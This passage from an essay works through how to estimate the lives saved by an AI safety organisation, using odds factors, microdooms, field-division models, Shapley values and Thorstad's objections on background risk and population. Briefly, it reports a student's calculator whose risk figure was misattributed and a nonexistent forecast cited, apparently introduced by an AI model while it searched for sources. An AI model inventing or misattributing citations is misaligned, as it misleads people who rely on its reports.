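In the second row, only the toss-up contributes, and 20% of 250 microdooms is 50. This is equivalent to multiplying the overall odds by about 1.0003. So a founder who judged that the organisation would multiply the odds by 1.001 in a toss-up world, then applied that factor to an overall probability of 80%, would overstate the effect by a factor of about three. The formula doesn't reveal this error because the only probability it uses is the overall one.

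Some people who work on AI risk hold views close to the last row. In a 2024 online argument about how much luck could still affect the outcome, one researcher wrote that the outcome was probably already physically determined, though nobody could yet tell which way. A critic asked why anyone with that view would work on AI safety rather than pay for bed nets. The researcher answered that a determined outcome is no reason to give up. That is correct if what people decide to do is part of what determines the result. The critic's objection holds only if the result would be the same whatever they did. The more probability someone gives to that, the less they should expect a small organisation to achieve.

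### Whether anyone has the numbers

Some readers were puzzled by the discussion of log odds. One told Christiano that log odds might make the calculations easier if people were measuring precise probabilities, but that they had seen no argument about the chances of success that was rigorous enough for the calculations to be useful.

Readers agreed that Yudkowsky didn't mean his "0%" chance of survival literally, but they disagreed about what he did mean. One wondered whether it was 0.1%, 0.001% or something far smaller. A colleague at MIRI said that one in a billion would be a crazy figure and that it would be astonishing if Yudkowsky's were that low. The log-odds framework doesn't require an answer, because doubling the odds of survival is one bit at any of these levels. But the number of lives saved depends heavily on the starting probability. One bit is worth about 1,000 microdooms if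 survival starts at 0.1%, and a thousandth of a microdoom if it starts at one in a billion.

People can use bits to compare two pieces of research without first agreeing on a baseline that none of them knows. But they need a baseline to estimate lives saved, or lives saved per dollar.

Making log odds the final goal can also lead to choices that lower the chance of survival. A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives an average chance of 0.55%, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should take it. But averaging the log odds makes the coin toss equivalent to a flat chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising log odds would reject it.

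Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term. He compared them to a gambler's habit of staking only part of a bankroll. Someone who expects to make many more bets should turn down one with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. Similarly, people with poor chances and many projects still ahead should look for gains that build on each other. Over the long term, he wrote, "you play for absolute probabilities". An estimate of lives saved is a final assessment, where even Yudkowsky, who proposed counting in bits, did not want them to replace probability.

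### Three numbers that people mix up

The village lifeguard cuts the chance of a drowning from 5% to 2%. This is a 60% relative cut in the risk, and it multiplies the odds of a summer without a drowning by about 2.6, from 19:1 to 49:1. A council that heard only "60%" or only "2.6" could not work out the expected lives saved.

Relative reductions in risk are especially easy to misread. *What's the Risk*, an introduction to medical statistics, compares a study where two groups had risks of 0.2% and 0.1% with one where the risks were 90% and 45%. In both studies one group's risk is half the other's, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second.

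Howes noticed that, for extinction, the value of halving a risk also depends on whether the risk is one-off or yearly. Halving a one-off risk from 50% to 25% does fifty times as much good as halving one from 1% to 0.5%. If the risks are yearly and the cut lasts, halving the smaller one does more good. Halving a yearly risk of 50% raises humanity's expected survival time from two years to four, while halving a yearly risk of 1% raises it from 100 years to 200. The founder's claim is about the single probability of surviving to 2100, so the one-off comparison applies.

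An update in belief is different from a change in the risk itself. If the councillor learns that the teenagers have stopped swimming out to the deep water, and lowers the estimated probability of a drowning from 5% to 2%, the numbers and the odds factor of 2.6 are the same as for the lifeguard. But the council has saved nobody, because the lake was already safer than the councillor had thought.

Christiano's example combines the two. In his story, the breakthrough looked practical, pointed towards ways of attacking other problems, and suggested that the difficulties "may be more tractable than we thought". The last part is news about the world, because if the problems are easier than people believed, they would have been easier without the research too. Suppose this news alone would have lowered Christiano's estimate from 20% to 14%. Then the research itself lowered the risk from 14% to 10%,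 so it deserves credit for 4 percentage points, or 0.55 of the 1.17 bits. Christiano didn't give such a split because he didn't need one to show how two people could agree, but a donor paying for the research does need one.

A study's findings can't lower the estimated risk on average. If a study is equally likely to show that the risk is 10% or 30%, the estimate beforehand should already be 20%, which is the average of the two possible results. The study saves lives only if someone acts on what it finds, for example by delaying a system that turns out to be dangerous.

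If the founder's test shows that current AI systems hide very little, the founder and everyone else may reasonably become more optimistic, and their estimated odds of survival could rise by far more than a tenth of a percent. Almost none of that rise should count towards the factor of 1.001, which covers only the effect of what companies do differently because the test exists.

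## Estimating how much one organisation changes the odds

So far the founder has given no reason for choosing 1.001 over 1.01 or 1.00001. People who want to base such a number on reasoning usually either estimate what all AI safety work achieves and divide it among the people doing it, or list the things that would have to go right and multiply their probabilities.

### Dividing the field's effect among its workers

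In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for comparing ways of doing good, tried the division with three simple models. All three assume a workforce of 350 people and give results in microdooms.

One model assumes diminishing returns. A field of 100,000 people, which the writer treats as the ideal size, would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. A formula that reproduces the published result is

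fall in risk from *n* workers = 20 points × ln(n) / ln(100,000).

The 351st worker then lowers the risk by about 49 microdooms. Nobody could know the ideal size, but it makes little difference, since raising it to 10 million only reduces the estimate to 35 microdooms. The 20-point figure matters much more, because if it is really 2 points, the estimate falls to 5 microdooms.

Another model assumes that risk falls linearly as the field grows. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers would lower it by about 10 microdooms.

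The last one assumes that the existing 350 people already lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of them produce 90% of the effect. The median worker then accounts for 31 microdooms and the worker at the 90th percentile for 269. The average is 286, so more than nine in ten workers fall below it.

In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. The 351st lowers it by only 49 microdooms. This marginal effect, the difference that one more person makes to a field that already exists, is the relevant figure for anyone starting an organisation. On this model, a newcomer who divides the whole field's achievement by its headcount will overstate their own contribution by a factor of about six.

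Some people doubt that returns diminish so smoothly. In an earlier discussion of the same question, a sceptic suggested that one brilliant researcher might have no chance of making AI safe alone, but an organisation built around that person might have one. If so, the tenth hire could matter more than the first, and multiplying one worker's effect by ten would understate what a team of ten can do. The founder can reasonably make this argument, but would need to explain what the ten can do together that they couldn't do working separately.

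The marginal effect also shrinks as the field grows. A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working on AI safety, 600 of them in technical research. Under the logarithmic model, each newcomer to a field of that size would avert about 16 microdooms, and a team of ten would avert 158. The founder, who believes humanity has an 80% chance of surviving anyway, claims 160.

The match is a fragile coincidence. The models count careers, while the founder's staff have funding for five years. The writer called the models extremely naive and simply chose the 20 points. Still, the comparison shows that 1.001 is an ordinary claim by the standards of people who already think the field as a whole can remove a large part of the risk. People who doubt the field can do that have no reason to accept the figure.

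### Five percent of what?

A calculation that appeared on LessWrong in April 2026 divides the field's effect in the same way but counts years of life. It has a cautious version and a central one:

| | Cautious | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years that extinction would destroy | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| What the field's research achieves | 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk | 50% chance of a 5% reduction in risk |
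| Life-years saved by the field | 8.3 million | 12.5 billion |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Life-years saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |

The cautious estimate is that a year's work saves about 40 years of life, or roughly one person. The central estimate is a million years of life, which the writer converted to one life for every five minutes of work. The writer also tried a high estimate, in which the population grows until the heat death of the universe, but gave up when the calculator failed.

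The "5% reduction in risk" could mean 5 percentage points or a twentieth of the existing risk. The calculation multiplies 5% by the life-years at stake without including a probability of catastrophe, which is correct for percentage points. If the writer meant a twentieth of the risk, the calculation is correct only if everyone would die without the research. On that reading, a risk estimate of 20% would reduce the 5 million life-years per researcher to 1 million, and an estimate of 3% would reduce them to 150,000.

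If the figures are read as percentage points, the whole field lowers the risk by 2.5 points in the central version, which is 10 microdooms for each of the 2,500 researchers. In the cautious version, it is 0.01 microdooms per researcher. Both are averages, so neither gives the effect of one more researcher.

### Multiplying the steps

The other route starts with a story about how catastrophe might be averted and puts a probability on each step. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* lays out such a chain in order to criticise it. Its writer edits AI safety research for a living but gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. The chain runs:

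1. AI has a 6% chance of killing everyone.
2. There are interventions that would remove 10% of that risk.
3. People have a 10% chance of identifying them.
4. Having identified them, people have a 10% chance of carrying them out successfully.

The product is 60 microdooms, or 480,000 expected lives saved with 8 billion lives at stake. If saving a life from malaria costs $4,000, the plan would be worth pursuing at any cost up to $1.92 billion.

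The writer thought the third and fourth figures were far too optimistic, because engineering ideas seldom work the first time, governments find it hard to agree, and hardly anyone has managed to slow down a technology with so much money behind it. On this view, the real chance of success was low enough that malaria nets would save more lives in expectation.

The essay originally gave the second figure as 1% but multiplied by 1 instead of 0.01, which made the total 100 times too high, at about 4.8 million. A reader pointed out that the answer should have been 48,000. The writer agreed, then changed the 1% to 10%, explaining that an overall chance of success of 1 in 1,000 felt about as plausible as 1 in 10,000. That brought the total to 480,000. The writer was open about the change, but if the two chances seem about equally plausible, so do totals of 48,000 and 480,000.

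The same reader had a more basic objection, that people who split a claim into parts and give each part a reasonable-sounding probability can get "basically arbitrary" results, because what sounds reasonable doesn't change enough with the size of the part. In the chain above, if we combine the third and fourth steps into a single question, whether anyone will find and carry out an intervention that works, 10% sounds about as sensible as it did for each half, and the total becomes 4.8 million lives. If we instead split each of the three 10% steps in two and put 10% on all six, the total is 480. To keep the original answer, each of the six would have to be about 32%.

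ControlAI's co-author distrusted a list of barriers for this reason. Lists can also make an estimate too high, because someone who lists many separate ways a project might succeed, and gives each a modest chance, will end up with a high total. People also tend to drift towards 50% on hard questions, or forget to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

One protection is to recombine the estimates and check whether the result is believable. The reader did this with the essay's first set of numbers. They implied a 94% chance that there was no problem and, if there was one, less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of fixing it. The reader asked why the problem should be either absent or hopeless, when it might be one that a thousand researchers could solve in ten years. The writer replied that 1 in 10,000 felt about right. The reader thought the chance of preventing a catastrophe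 was nearer 1 in 10. Neither had much evidence, but they had learned that they disagreed about whether problems of moderate difficulty exist, which was not apparent from the three 10% figures.

The chain also doesn't specify who will do all this. If it describes the work of the whole field, and the founder's ten people are about 1% of the field, we are again dividing the field's effect equally among its people, and the ten people's share is 0.6 microdooms.

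Steps are more useful when they follow one organisation's own plan. The founder puts the chance that the leading AI companies adopt the test for hidden abilities at 10%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, adoption would have to remove 0.8% of that risk to justify the claimed 160 microdooms. For example, 8% of catastrophes could involve a hidden ability that only this test finds, and companies could act on the warning in time in 10% of those cases. A specialist could dispute the 8%, someone who has worked at an AI company could dispute the second 10%, and everyone will know within five years whether the companies adopted the test.

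### A calculator with the wrong risk in it

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania was choosing between safety research and starting a business in order to give the profits away. With help from an AI model, the student built a spreadsheet to compare the two. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, described these default settings:

| Input | Default |
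|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk that each doubling of research effort removes | 5% |
| The field's total research effort | 15,000 researcher-years |
| The student's own contribution | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share of it that nobody else would have supplied | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 |

The 1.7 researcher-years come from a career of 3.6 years. Hazem expected to graduate in May 2029 and assumed that safety careers would end around 2033, when artificial general intelligence would either make the work unnecessary or kill everyone. New researchers also produce less than experienced ones. Hazem used data on Norwegian academics to count each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and each later year as 0.7.

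Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. If each doubling cuts a 0.75% risk by 5%, this lowers the risk by 0.06 microdooms, and taking the 30% share of that leaves 0.018 microdooms. Across 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, that saves about 1,650 lives. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost $6.6 million.

Hazem's figure was $13.6 million, about twice as much. In a comment, Hazem mentioned a reduction of 7% per doubling rather than 5%, but that would explain well under half of the gap. The rest of the published arithmetic follows. Hazem assumed that gifts to health charities keep only 74% of their value if advanced AI may arrive soon, so matching $13.6 million would take $18.4 million in donations. That is $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years, and by this estimate a student who couldn't expect to give that much should choose research.

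Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on questions about politics and technology. On May 18 a member pointed out that the group had never published such a number. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, about 33 times higher. Even the most optimistic of its 11 forecasters had said 3%. Hazem apologised, could not remember where the 0.75% had come from, and suspected it had slipped in while the AI model was looking for sources.

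Since the calculator multiplies everything by the risk, the correction passes straight through to the answer:

| Risk of catastrophe | Who gave it | Yearly donations needed to match the career |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament | $2.6 million |
| 0.75% | The mistaken default | $5.1 million |
| 3% | Samotsvety's lowest individual forecast | $20 million |
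| 14% | Samotsvety members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism | $95 million |
| 25% | Samotsvety's combined forecast | $170 million |
| 91.5% | Samotsvety's highest individual forecast | $620 million |

Using the inputs as Hazem described them would halve every figure in the last column. The larger figures also assume that research removes a constant share of the risk. If research instead multiplies the odds of survival by a constant factor, raising the risk estimate from 0.75% to 25% multiplies the figure by 25, to about $130 million. Under the same assumption, a risk estimate of 91.5% gives $53 million, compared with $620 million in the table. A takeover is also not the same as extinction, and Samotsvety's 25% assumes that no other catastrophe comes first.

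The date was wrong too. Hazem had cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that does not exist. In its real one, Samotsvety (2023) gave 2041 as the average year by which its members thought artificial general intelligence had an even chance of having arrived. Working until 2041 would give the student nearly 12 years in the field, worth about 8 researcher-years. But everyone else would keep working as well. If the field grew by 21% a year, the rate Hazem cites for technical research, its total effort by 2041 would be about five times larger, which cancels the gain. The career would achieve about as much as before, spread over three times as many years, so the yearly figure would fall by about two-thirds. (The member who reported the errors considered the 2023 forecast badly out of date by then anyway.)

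Hazem left the post unchanged apart from a warning that other numbers in it were probably wrong and that it now only showed what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought the post basically held up, because the true figures made the case for safety work even stronger.

That is right about the direction. A risk of 0.75% is also a reasonable assumption for a sceptic, since it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% in the same tournament. But a 33-fold error in the most disputed input went uncorrected for almost six weeks, in a post that people read and praised. I suspect nobody checked the figure because the conclusion didn't depend on it.

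 A student can no more give away $5 million a year than $170 million.

There is even less evidence for the 5% per doubling. It comes from a comment on someone else's estimate in 2022, in which a reader suggested 5% to 10% to allow for diminishing returns. Hazem called it the input they were least confident about and said that nobody had measured it. Because the inputs are multiplied together, one sufficiently sceptical belief is enough to reject a career in AI safety, although Hazem argued that a person would have to hold many at once. For example, if each doubling removes 0.05% of the risk, the $5.1 million a year becomes $51,000, which a well-paid graduate could donate.

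Converting all these estimates to microdooms per person, before any allowance for replacement, makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|
| April 2026 life-years, cautious | 0.01 |
| Hazem's inputs, 0.75% risk | 0.06 |
| Hazem's inputs, 25% risk | 2 |
| 2023 linear model | 10 |
| April 2026 life-years, central | 10 |
| 2023 Pareto model, median worker | 31 |
| 2023 logarithmic model | 49 |
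| 2023 Pareto model, 90th percentile | 269 |

The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different guesses about how much the field as a whole can achieve, and partly because some cover a short first job and others a whole career. Hazem's result is near the bottom in microdooms but comes to millions of dollars a year because it counts 90 billion people. With only the 8 billion now alive, the stated inputs give about $220,000 a year at a risk of 0.75%.

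### Who would have done the work anyway

Hazem's 30% allows for the possibility that an equally good applicant would have taken the same job. Hazem called the figure a judgment call and offered one piece of evidence. Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. Hazem took this as a sign that good people are hard to replace, but more applicants for each job should make any one of them easier to replace, unless most of the newcomers can't do the work.

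*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* makes the value of a career change depend on the number of jobs, the number of applicants and how talent varies among them. The 2023 Pareto model shows how much that variation matters. A worker at the 90th percentile accounts for 269 microdooms and one at the 80th for 106. If the worker at the 80th percentile would otherwise have had the job, hiring the one at the 90th adds 163 microdooms, or about 61% of the 269. In the middle of the ranking, where the 50th percentile accounts for 31 microdooms and the 40th for 24, the same calculation gives only 23%. Hazem's 30% would suit an applicant a little above the middle. These figures assume that employers can tell the two applicants apart, which is hard to do from an interview.

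This problem also applies to a founder, who creates jobs instead of competing for them but may fill them with people from other safety groups. Suppose each of the ten staff accounts for 16 microdooms at the new organisation, for a total of 160, and seven of them would otherwise have worked at other safety groups and accounted for 12 each. If those groups can't replace them, the field loses 84 microdooms and the organisation's net contribution is 76. If the groups hire people from outside the field who account for 9 each, the loss is only 21 and the net contribution is 139. The founder's factor of 1.001 falls to about 1.0005 in the first case and 1.0009 in the second.

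The same reasoning applies to money. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against assuming that everyone else would act the same if one organisation disappeared. In its example, the Against Malaria Foundation pays $1 million for bed nets, and if it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them. The foundation's effect is therefore $500,000 worth of nets, plus whatever good the department does with the $500,000 it saved. A funder's commitment can also have the opposite effect, drawing in another funder who would have spent the money on something worse. If the founder's $10 million would otherwise have gone to another safety group, the estimate has to subtract the good that group would have done with it.

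### When everyone claims the same result

Even careful estimates of each contributor's effect can add up to more than their combined effect. In another example from the same essay, a donor called Victoria gives $1 million to effective animal charities. She would not have done so without one organisation that persuaded her to pledge the money and another that told her where to send it. If any of the three were missing, the $1 million would not arrive, so each has a counterfactual effect of $1 million. Their combined effect is also $1 million. Each figure is correct, but they should not be added, because each compares the real world with a different imaginary one.

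The same applies to the founder's test if it needs the ten staff to build it, a regulator to require it and AI companies to run it. Each of these three groups can truthfully claim the full 160 microdooms, so a donor who adds their claims together will count 480.

Adding up individual effects can also understate the combined effect. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so each had almost no counterfactual effect on whether the world got it. The logarithmic model is somewhat similar. Each of its 350 workers makes a marginal difference of about 49 microdooms, which adds up to 1.7 percentage points, but together they lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points.

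In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends a method from game theory for dividing credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Participants are assumed to join the project one at a time, and each is credited with the average of what their arrival adds across every possible order. If the founder's team and the AI companies are both indispensable to the test, whichever joins second adds all 160 microdooms, so each gets 80 on average.

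Sempere's best argument for Shapley values is about coordination. Twenty people can either do separate projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200, or join one project that is worth 100 and needs all of them. Anyone who looks only at their own counterfactual effect compares 100 with 10 and joins the big project, so the total is 100 instead of 200. Under Shapley values, each person's share of the big project is 5, so they stay with their own. The defence of counterfactuals, in the discussion under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, is that a proper estimate of someone's effect would also count the work they draw others away from. That is correct in principle, but, as a critic there replied, organisations that publish impact figures seldom do this.

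However, Shapley values can mislead the founder when making this decision. Suppose a rival team is certain to build an equally good test. The founder's organisation then has zero counterfactual effect, but its Shapley value is still about 27 microdooms, with another 27 for the rival and 107 for the companies. Those values may be a fair way to share a prize afterwards, but they don't justify spending $10 million on a second test.

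The values also depend on who counts as one participant. Sempere imagines a charity that sends reminders and gets 500,000 more people vaccinated, using clinics that an Indian state has built. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each for the same work. An exact calculation also needs the result for every possible combination of participants, and ten participants have 1,024 combinations. For AI safety, each combination would need its own probability of catastrophe, and people can't agree on even a single such probability.

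A donor can use the helpful part of this idea without the averaging by adding up the cost of everything a result needs. At $10 million for 160 microdooms, the founder's test costs $62,500 per microdoom. If the companies would have to spend another $10 million to run it, and would otherwise spend that money on their own safety work, the cost is $125,000 per microdoom.

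## Converting a change in probability into lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive now. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, lowering its probability by one microdoom saves 8,300 lives in expectation. The founder's 160 microdooms come to about 1.3 million lives, or $7.50 each on a budget of $10 million. That is with the founder's 80% chance of survival. From other starting points, the same factor gives:

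| Chance of survival without the organisation | Fall in risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 microdooms | 82,000 | $120 |
| 80% | 160 microdooms | 1.3 million | $7.50 |
| 99.62% | 3.8 microdooms | 31,000 | $320 |

Even $320 per life is about a tenth of the lowest current figure for saving a life through GiveWell's charities. If the founder's factor is right, the organisation is therefore very cost-effective when counting only people now alive. The number of future people matters more to donors who think the true factor is much smaller.

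### Lives or years of life

Nobody saves a life for ever, so some people prefer to count the years gained. Assume, for simplicity, that people alive today have anywhere from 0 to 80 years left, in equal numbers. The average is 40 years, and one microdoom is worth about 330,000 years of life if the catastrophe would have come tomorrow. If it would have come later, people now alive have less to lose:

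| Catastrophe would come in | Today's people still alive then | Average loss per person alive today | Founder's cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 40 years | $0.19 |
| 20 years | 75% | 22.5 years | $0.33 |
| 40 years | 50% | 10 years | $0.75 |
| 60 years | 25% | 2.5 years | $3.00 |

If the population stayed level, the number of deaths would hardly change over those 60 years, but by the end three-quarters of the victims would be people who haven't been born yet. An estimate of "lives saved by 2100" that uses today's population therefore includes many future people, though this is usually not stated.

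An early catastrophe would also reduce the good that other charities do. When SoGive, a British group that assesses charities, tried to set a fair price for reducing extinction risk, a reader recalled that GiveWell treats a life saved as about 40 extra years. If everyone will die in five years, the reader argued, saving a life with bed nets adds only five years, so bed nets would have to be eight times cheaper to do as much good per pound. That is correct if the catastrophe is certain. If there is a 20% chance of it in five years and no danger otherwise, saving a life adds 33 years on average, and the value of bed nets falls by less than a fifth.

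Counting years can change whether slowing AI down seems worthwhile. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. An organisation that reduces the risk by delaying AI would then have to subtract the years of life people lose while waiting for AI's benefits. The founder's test would need no such subtraction if it makes the same systems safer without delaying them.

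### The next few generations

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, used an intermediate approach that she called the common-sense case. It counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally, assumes that population and quality of life stay near present levels or rise slightly, and gives no value to animals or to people who live later. Duffy, then in her early twenties, chose 120 years to cover the lives of her future grandchildren and 180 to cover those of her great-great-grandchildren.

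Eight billion people living for 150 years each would live 1.2 trillion years in total, so one microdoom is worth about 1.2 million years of life. This is less than four times the figure for people now alive.

Duffy compared twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, with malaria nets, which in her model save 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. A project expected to lower the risk by 0.2 basis points per billion dollars saves 13 years per $1,000, one expected to lower it by 1.6 saves 188, and one expected to lower it by 7.2 saves 844. Projects that achieve more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars save at least ten times as many years per dollar as the nets.

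The founder's 160 microdooms for $10 million equal 160 basis points per billion dollars. Duffy classed a project with an expected 72 basis points per billion as implausible. But the same odds factor gives 9.9 basis points per billion if the chance of survival is 1% and 3.8 if it is 99.62%, and she thought some projects with figures of about that size were possible.

She also cites the forecaster Eli Lifland, who estimated that reducing catastrophic risks could save a present-day life for $125 to $1,250. Lifland thought that people would probably still need to give some weight to future generations to prefer this work to global health or animal welfare on cost grounds.

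### Everyone who might ever live

With no cut-off date, the figures become enormous. SoGive estimated that extinction could mean the loss of between 8 × 10⁹ and 5 × 10⁵⁵ morally valuable beings, so lowering its probability by one basis point saves between 8 × 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives. The lower figure, 800,000, is one ten-thousandth of the people now alive.

Four assumptions account for the gap: how long humanity could last, how many beings could live at one time, which kinds of being count, and how much each counts. SoGive's high case allows for up to 100 billion years, while a more modest case allows for 800,000. Its calculator lets users set separate weights for humans, other vertebrates, invertebrates and future beings. At SoGive's usual limit of £5,000 per life, a change of one basis point would be worth from £4 billion to about 10⁴¹ times all the money in the world.

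Readers questioned both the upper figure and the inclusion of animals. The upper figure would overstate the loss if another civilisation would fill the same galaxies after humanity died out, because much of what humanity might have created would exist anyway. Most catastrophes that killed every human would leave other animals alive, so an estimate should count animals as lost only if the catastrophe destroys the whole biosphere, as an AI seeking resources might.

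At this scale, "lives saved" also refers almost entirely to people who would otherwise never be born, rather than people who would otherwise die. Some philosophers see no moral value in creating extra happy people, and on their view the total is again close to the figures in the first table.

### Three objections from a philosopher

In 2013 Bostrom gave an example he considered conservative, in which one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years and each person lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or a hundredth of a microdoom, would be worth 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this calculation and others like it mislead people in three ways.

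The 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity survives ten million centuries. Thorstad distinguishes the cumulative risk over that period from the risk in any one century. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even one in 100 million, *r* has to fall to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. So a seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk could require an enormous reduction in the risk in every future century, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

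Toby Ord, a philosopher who had published his own estimates of these risks, replied in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He pointed out that there only has to be some chance of that improvement happening for reasons other than the project a donor pays for, and suggested that one in a million would be enough. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has lasted 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature.

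The chance of the later improvement has to go into the multiplication, even though Ord is right that the improvement is separate from the donor's project. If that chance is one in a million, Bostrom's 100 million lives become 100, and one microdoom is worth 10,000 future lives, about as many as the 8,300 present ones. Ord's guess was much higher, which makes it one of the most important inputs in the estimate.

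Thorstad's next objection concerns background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project leaves untouched. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats. They assumed that humanity would otherwise number 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad put the same spending into a world where the total risk is 20% in every century:

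| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk, biological risk cut in every century | With 20% total risk, biological risk cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 20,000 in a million | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

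(The inputs in the top row give an upper figure of $0.50, so the published $5 looks like a slip.)

Thorstad takes about $100 per year of life as the benchmark for the best health charities. Most of the original figures beat it, but none in the last column do. The last two columns differ only in how long the reduction in risk lasts, which Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* calls its persistence. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. A founder who claims a lasting reduction has to explain who will maintain it after the five years of funding end.

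The remaining objection is that estimates like Bostrom's are based on how many people a place could support, rather than on how many children demographers expect people to have. Women have about 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in most rich countries the average is well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the worldwide average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off.

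Adding them to the people now alive makes one microdoom worth 28,000 to 38,000 lives, and the founder's 160 microdooms worth 4.5 to 6.1 million. The whole human future then adds about as much to the estimate as the next few generations do in Duffy's common-sense case.

Thorstad considers two ways the decline in birth rates might reverse. Groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. He doubts both, because birth rates are falling in those groups too, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. His doubts are reasonable for the next century or two, but nobody can predict family size over thousands of years from a few decades of data.

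A small future would also narrow the gap between extinction and lesser disasters. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden study whether a shock that kills only part of the population could have comparably lasting effects on its size. The same reasoning applies to a child saved from malaria, who may have children and grandchildren. Someone who counts descendants when estimating the effect of an AI safety organisation should also count them for bed nets.

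### Why a high risk can make survival worth less

People usually argue for work on extinction by saying that the risk is high. Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that this can weaken the case, and the mathematics is short. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value *v*, and that each brings the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

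v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's *v* and still has that expected future ahead of it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. Lowering this century's risk by *a* is therefore worth *a* × *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, survival is worth five centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth a thousand. With 10 billion lives in each century, one microdoom is worth 50,000 lives at the higher risk and 10 million at the lower. The first figure is smaller because people who escape one catastrophe in the riskier world will probably run into another fairly soon.

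Removing a fixed share of the risk gives a different result. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it by f × r, and multiplying that by v/r gives f × v. Because r cancels, halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth one extra century.

If we treat the years to 2100 as one century and write *s* for the chance of survival, the factor of 1.001 lowers the risk by about 0.001 × s(1 − s). Survival is worth v/(1 − s), so the (1 − s) terms cancel and the benefit is 0.001 × s × v. That is 8 million lives for the founder, who puts survival at 80%, and 10 million for an optimist who puts it at 99.62%. The founder's estimate was more than 40 times the optimist's when we counted only people now alive, but it is slightly lower when we count future people and assume the same risk recurs every century. A pessimist who puts survival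 at 1% gets only 100,000 lives, hardly more than the 82,000 among people now alive, because on that view humanity would be very unlikely to survive the next century even if it survived this one.

### If the danger passes

The main reply is that the risk won't stay high. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan: humanity has to get through a dangerous period, and will be much safer if it does. He calculated what it is worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. The results are in present-day centuries of human life:

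| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

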